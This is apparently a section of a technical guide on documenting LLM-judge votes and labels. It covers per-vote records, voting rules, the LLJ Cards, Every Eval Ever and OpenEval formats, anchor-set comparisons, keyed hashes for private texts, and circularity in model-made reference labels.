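A labelling team should never overwrite votes. In the database that Batzner and colleagues maintain, a correction is a new record that points to the old one, so earlier analyses remain reproducible. A labelling team can do the same by giving each repeated call a new run number.

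### A record for each label

The label needs its own record because the same votes can produce different labels. The record should list the votes used, the rule for combining them, any votes left out and why, and any human review.

The name of a rule is often too vague to show how the judges' scores were combined. Microsoft's *Grader*, the documentation for a tool that scores outputs with a panel of judges, describes a "majority" rule that returns 1 if more than half the judges pass an item, 0 if more than half fail it, and the judges' mean score if they tie. Suppose the pass mark is 0.5 and four judges score an item 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. The judges tie, so the tool returns their mean, 0.55. Someone who finds 0.55 in the dataset could easily mistake it for the share of judges who passed the item.

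Software can also make individual votes hard to recover. The jury function in TruLens' *LLM Jury* returns one combined score and puts each judge's own score in a text field with the explanations. A team has to extract the individual scores from that text before it can calculate agreement. It is easier to store them in separate columns from the start.

The record of a human review should include why the item was selected, because anyone who later estimates accuracy needs the reason to weight random and targeted items correctly. It should also show whether the reviewer saw the panel's votes before deciding.

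### One item from vote to label

The example below uses the pair about home workouts, in which response A recommends seeing a doctor and a coach and response B lists exercises. The votes and other details are invented. This is the record of one vote:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Vote | 04217 |
| Item | workout-0182 |
| Content hashes | Prompt 7be1…, response A 03fa…, response B c95d… |
| Codebook | Version 1.3 |
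| Judge | gpt-5-2025-08-07, through OpenAI's own service, 1 December 2026 |
| Prompt | Template 7, with the full text as sent |
| Settings | Low reasoning effort, limit of 2,000 tokens, default temperature |
| Order | B first, A second |
| Run | 1 |
| Raw output | "The first response names exercises the user can start today. Verdict: 1" |
| Parsed vote | B |
| Parse status | Readable on the first attempt |

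The verdict "1" means B only because B came first. If the order isn't recorded, someone reading the raw output a year later would probably take it as a vote for A.

Five judges each voted in both orders, which gives ten votes for the label:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Item | workout-0182 |
| Votes used | Eight, from judges 1, 2, 4 and 5 |
| Votes left out | Two from judge 3, which chose the first position both times |
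| Rule | One vote per judge if its two verdicts match, then a majority; ties go to a person |
| Panel's result | B, with three of four judges |
| Human review | Reviewer 2 chose B on 3 December 2026 without seeing the votes |
| Reason for review | Random sample of one item in 50 |
| Final label | B |

If the team later prefers another rule, such as keeping a soft label of 0.75 for B, it can recalculate every label from the stored votes without calling the models again.

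### LLJ Cards

These records describe single votes and labels. Readers also need to know what the project was for and how the team arrived at its setup. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) offers 45 questions for documenting this, grouped into five cards. "LLJ" stands for a language model used as a judge.

Chehbouni and colleagues reviewed the literature on using judges for summarising text, aligning models with safety goals and labelling data. For each use, they looked at what makes an evaluation good and where evaluations go wrong, and they included work on human annotators. They then turned the recommendations into questions that follow the order in which people usually set up a judge.

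| Card | Questions | Examples of what it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Context | 1–9 | The task, the source of the items, the audience and the team's own background |
| Evaluation Criteria | 10–18 | The definition of the concept, what it misses and whose values it reflects |
| LLJ Prototyping | 19–27 | The test items, the models and prompts tried, and the reason for stopping |
| LLJ Pipeline | 28–37 | One judge or a jury, model version, access date, prompt, cost and final score |
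| LLJ Evaluation | 38–45 | Comparison with people, limitations and the harm that wrong results could do |

The prototyping card covers information that teams seldom publish. If a team tries 30 combinations of model and prompt, the best one may have scored highest partly by luck, and readers can allow for that only if they know about the other 29. Question 26 covers changes to the criteria after tuning, so answering it would reveal the codebook edit in the opening example.

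Chehbouni and colleagues also list details that published work often leaves out. Some papers refer to "off-the-shelf" models, or to "ChatGPT" without a version. Others omit the sampling settings or the full prompts. These examples come from earlier reviews, so they don't show how common each omission is.

The cards cover juries, but none of the questions requires a team to keep each judge's votes. Question 39, on results that aren't aggregated, comes closest. A team could therefore answer all 45 questions and still be unable to tell which judge disagreed on an item. Chehbouni and colleagues don't report testing the cards, so we don't know whether using them improves documentation.

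People may not fill in forms about how labels were made. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluation Cards* that forms and checklists duplicate work and have not been widely adopted. They favour extracting the information from existing files, which requires a common format.

### The Every Eval Ever format

Every Eval Ever is such a format, together with a public database on Hugging Face's website. It is designed for benchmark results, but many of these come from judges, and a labelling team needs most of the same fields. A record has five blocks:

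- the source, including who ran the evaluation and whether they also developed the model
- the model and how the evaluator accessed it
- the generation settings, such as temperature
- the results, including whether a higher score is better
- optional data on each item

The first four blocks go into one file for the whole run, and the item data go into a second file with one row per item. Each row has the item's identifier and hash, the input, the model's output, how a program extracted the answer, and the score. It can also include error messages and the number of tokens used.

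Converters create these files from the logs of three common frameworks: HELM, EleutherAI's lm-eval-harness and the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect AI. The Inspect converter copies the judge's name and prompt template if the log contains them. Contributors have added converters for public leaderboards.

By May 2026, the database covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, with results from 31 different formats. It shows how little evaluators usually report. On average across the formats, only 23% of records include the temperature and 27% name the platform that ran the model. Only about 2% of all results name the platform, because the largest sources rarely report it. More than 70% of the results come from alphaXiv, a website about research papers, and papers seldom include data on individual items.

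#### Room for several judges

The file for the whole run can describe a panel of judges. It lists a model for each judge and, optionally, a temperature and a weight. It also has fields for the judging prompt and the rule for combining scores. The rule can be a majority vote, an average, a weighted average or a median. A team that uses a veto or Dawid–Skene has to explain it in a free-form field.

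The file for individual items has no such list. Each row has one score, and its model field is meant for the model under test. A team that wants to store several judges' votes on one item has three options:

1. It can put all the votes in the row's free-form metadata. This is simple, but other teams' software won't know where to look for them.
2. It can treat each judge as a separate metric. The format already uses separate rows when one item counts towards several metrics, so each judge gets its own row and its own entry in the main file.
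3. It can treat each judge as the model under test. The text or pair is then the input, and the judge's reply is the output.

The third option suits labelling best because each row can store both the raw reply and the extracted vote. But the row also needs a value for whether the answer was correct, which is meaningless for an item without a reference label. The format can hold several judges' votes on one item, but it has no standard way to mark them as the votes of one panel and no dedicated field for presentation order.

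Parts of the format may change. EvalEval's *Review summary*, from the coalition of researchers behind the format, listed 79 open comments in July 2026 and none resolved. One contributor asked how to distinguish runs of the same model with different settings. The reply was that the timestamp keeps the identifiers unique, but that there is no good way to give such runs names that people can recognise. The coalition plans to support workflows with several models in a later version. IBM Research notes that support for human preference judgments is also partial.

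### What OpenEval and Evaluation Cards add

Every Eval Ever groups records by run, so it stores one judge's votes on a whole dataset together and different judges' votes on the same item separately. The format in OpenEval's *Item by item, toward the open science of AI evaluation* groups them by item instead, with a list of responses for each item and a list of scores for each response. A score can name the judge and include the rubric. In the example on OpenEval's website, Gemini 3 Pro answers a request from the benchmark WildBench, and GPT-4o scores the answer 0.78 using a checklist.

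The scores form a list, so three judges can each add a score to the same response. However, the example names the judge only as "gpt-4o", without a version or settings, while it describes the model under test in detail. There is also no separate place for the judge's raw reply.

A labelling team can get around this by again treating the judges as the models under test. The team stores each pair as an item and each judge's reply as a response, along with the judge's settings and the exact input it received, including the order of the pair. Keeping all the votes on an item together makes split votes easy to find. OpenEval holds more than 225,000 items and 8 million responses, so this structure evidently works at scale, though those responses are mostly ordinary benchmark answers.

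Evaluation Cards combine results from Every Eval Ever with descriptions of the benchmarks and models, but don't store votes. They let a reader see what is missing and whether two results are comparable. The software first has to identify names that may refer to the same model, such as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4". It then traces each score to a specific benchmark, subset and metric. For example, a score on "MATH" might be accuracy on the advanced problems in a 500-question version.

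Reuel and colleagues applied the cards to about 102,000 results. At least one setting needed to reproduce the result was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one organisation had reported results. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than the 5% threshold in about half of cases. These figures are about benchmark scores, so they are only indirect evidence about labelled datasets, but they suggest that disagreements like the one between the two teams are common where results can be checked.

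### Comparing labels across time and teams

Complete records show what changed between two sets of labels, but not how much each change mattered. To find out, a team needs to run a comparison:

1. Match the items by content hash and list those that appear in only one of the datasets.
2. Relabel a fixed *anchor set* of items whenever any part of a judge configuration changes.
3. Change one field at a time.
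4. Report how many items and judges the two datasets share, along with the agreement between their labels.

The anchor set should include a random sample of the data, because a set of only hard items would exaggerate the effect of every change. It also needs human reference labels and, like any validation sample, should not be used to improve the prompt.

Suppose the anchor set has 400 items with yes-or-no labels. Before changing anything, the team runs the old panel on it twice, and 12 labels differ (3%). It then replaces one judge's model with a newer version, and 36 labels differ from those of the first run (9%). Random variation alone would explain about a third of these. According to the human labels, 20 of the 36 changes corrected an error and 16 introduced one, so there is no clear evidence that the new version improves the labels.

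The team has to measure the random variation early, because it can't rerun the old panel after a provider withdraws one of the models. If a withdrawal is coming, the team should label the anchor set with the old and new models while both are available.

If the codebook and the model change at the same time, the anchor set shows only their combined effect. When both have to change, the team can run all four combinations of old and new model and codebook on the anchor set. This separates the two effects and shows whether they depend on each other, for example because only the new model follows a rule added in the new codebook.

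An agreement rate doesn't show whether labels changed mostly in one direction. If 4% of labels change from "no" to "yes" and 4% change from "yes" to "no", the share of "yes" labels stays the same. If 8% change from "no" to "yes" and none change back, the share rises by eight percentage points. Agreement is 92% in both cases, so the team should report the number of changes in each direction.

When two teams compare datasets, their agreement rate covers only the items they share. If one dataset has 10,000 items, the other has 8,000 and they share 6,000, a 90% agreement rate applies to those 6,000. Agreement is also weaker evidence that the labels are correct if the panels share judges. Two panels of five with three judges in common will often produce the same majority label, whether or not it is correct.

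### Publishing votes when the texts are private

A team that labels medical records or private messages usually can't publish them, but it can often publish the judges' votes. A table with the item number, judge configuration, presentation order, run number, vote and parse status is enough to recalculate agreement, find judges that duplicate each other or try another voting rule. The votes that Li, Yu and Li released for their 32 judges allow this kind of reanalysis. If the table also includes reference labels, other researchers can calculate accuracy and error correlations.

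Raw outputs are riskier, because judges often quote the text in their explanations. The team can withhold them and publish only the parsed votes, but outsiders then have to trust the parsing. As a compromise, the team can let an outside researcher check a sample of the raw outputs under a confidentiality agreement.

Content hashes can also reveal information, even though nobody can calculate the text from them. Anyone who guesses the text can hash the guess and see whether it matches. This is a risk for short or predictable texts, such as "I was diagnosed with diabetes". A *keyed hash* prevents this because it also depends on a secret number, so only people who have the number can test guesses. Two teams that share the number can still match their items.

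The common formats don't fully cover this case. Every Eval Ever requires an input in each item's row, so a team with private texts would have to enter a placeholder.

### Reference labels that models helped to make

The record of a reference label should also name any models used to produce it. Otherwise, a team may test a judge against labels produced with the same model or a closely related one.

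RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, used language models as judges to check the answers in its section on factual accuracy. This made it practical to build a large test, but a judge's score on that section measures both whether the judge recognises facts and whether it agrees with the models that checked the answers.

The effect can reverse a ranking of judges. Suppose the reference labels are wrong on 10% of items because the models that made them share a misconception. A judge that has the same misconception but is otherwise perfect will match every label and score 100%, while a judge that is right on every item will score 90%. A team that chooses its panel by these scores will prefer the worse judge.

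The database behind Every Eval Ever holds 1,379 results for RewardBench 2, with separate scores for factual accuracy, precise instruction following, maths, safety, focus and ties. The separate scores help because the developers didn't produce every part of the benchmark in the same way. But neither Every Eval Ever nor OpenEval has a dedicated field for who or what made a reference label. The benchmark descriptions in Evaluation Cards are a more natural place to record this, since they cover how developers built each benchmark.

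A dataset's builders should state which models wrote the responses, which filtered them, which chose the labels and how many labels people checked. A model that chose the labels decided which answers count as correct, so the team should leave it and its close relatives out of the comparison or report their scores separately. A model that only wrote responses didn't make that decision, but it may favour its own writing when it later acts as a judge.

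The team can estimate how much circularity matters by having people label a random sample of the reference items without seeing the old labels. If one judge matches the old labels on 95% of the sample and the human labels on 85%, while another matches both on 88%, the first judge's lead on the old labels probably comes from errors it shares with the models that made them. This check is unnecessary for labels that a program can determine, such as whether a reply stays under a word limit.
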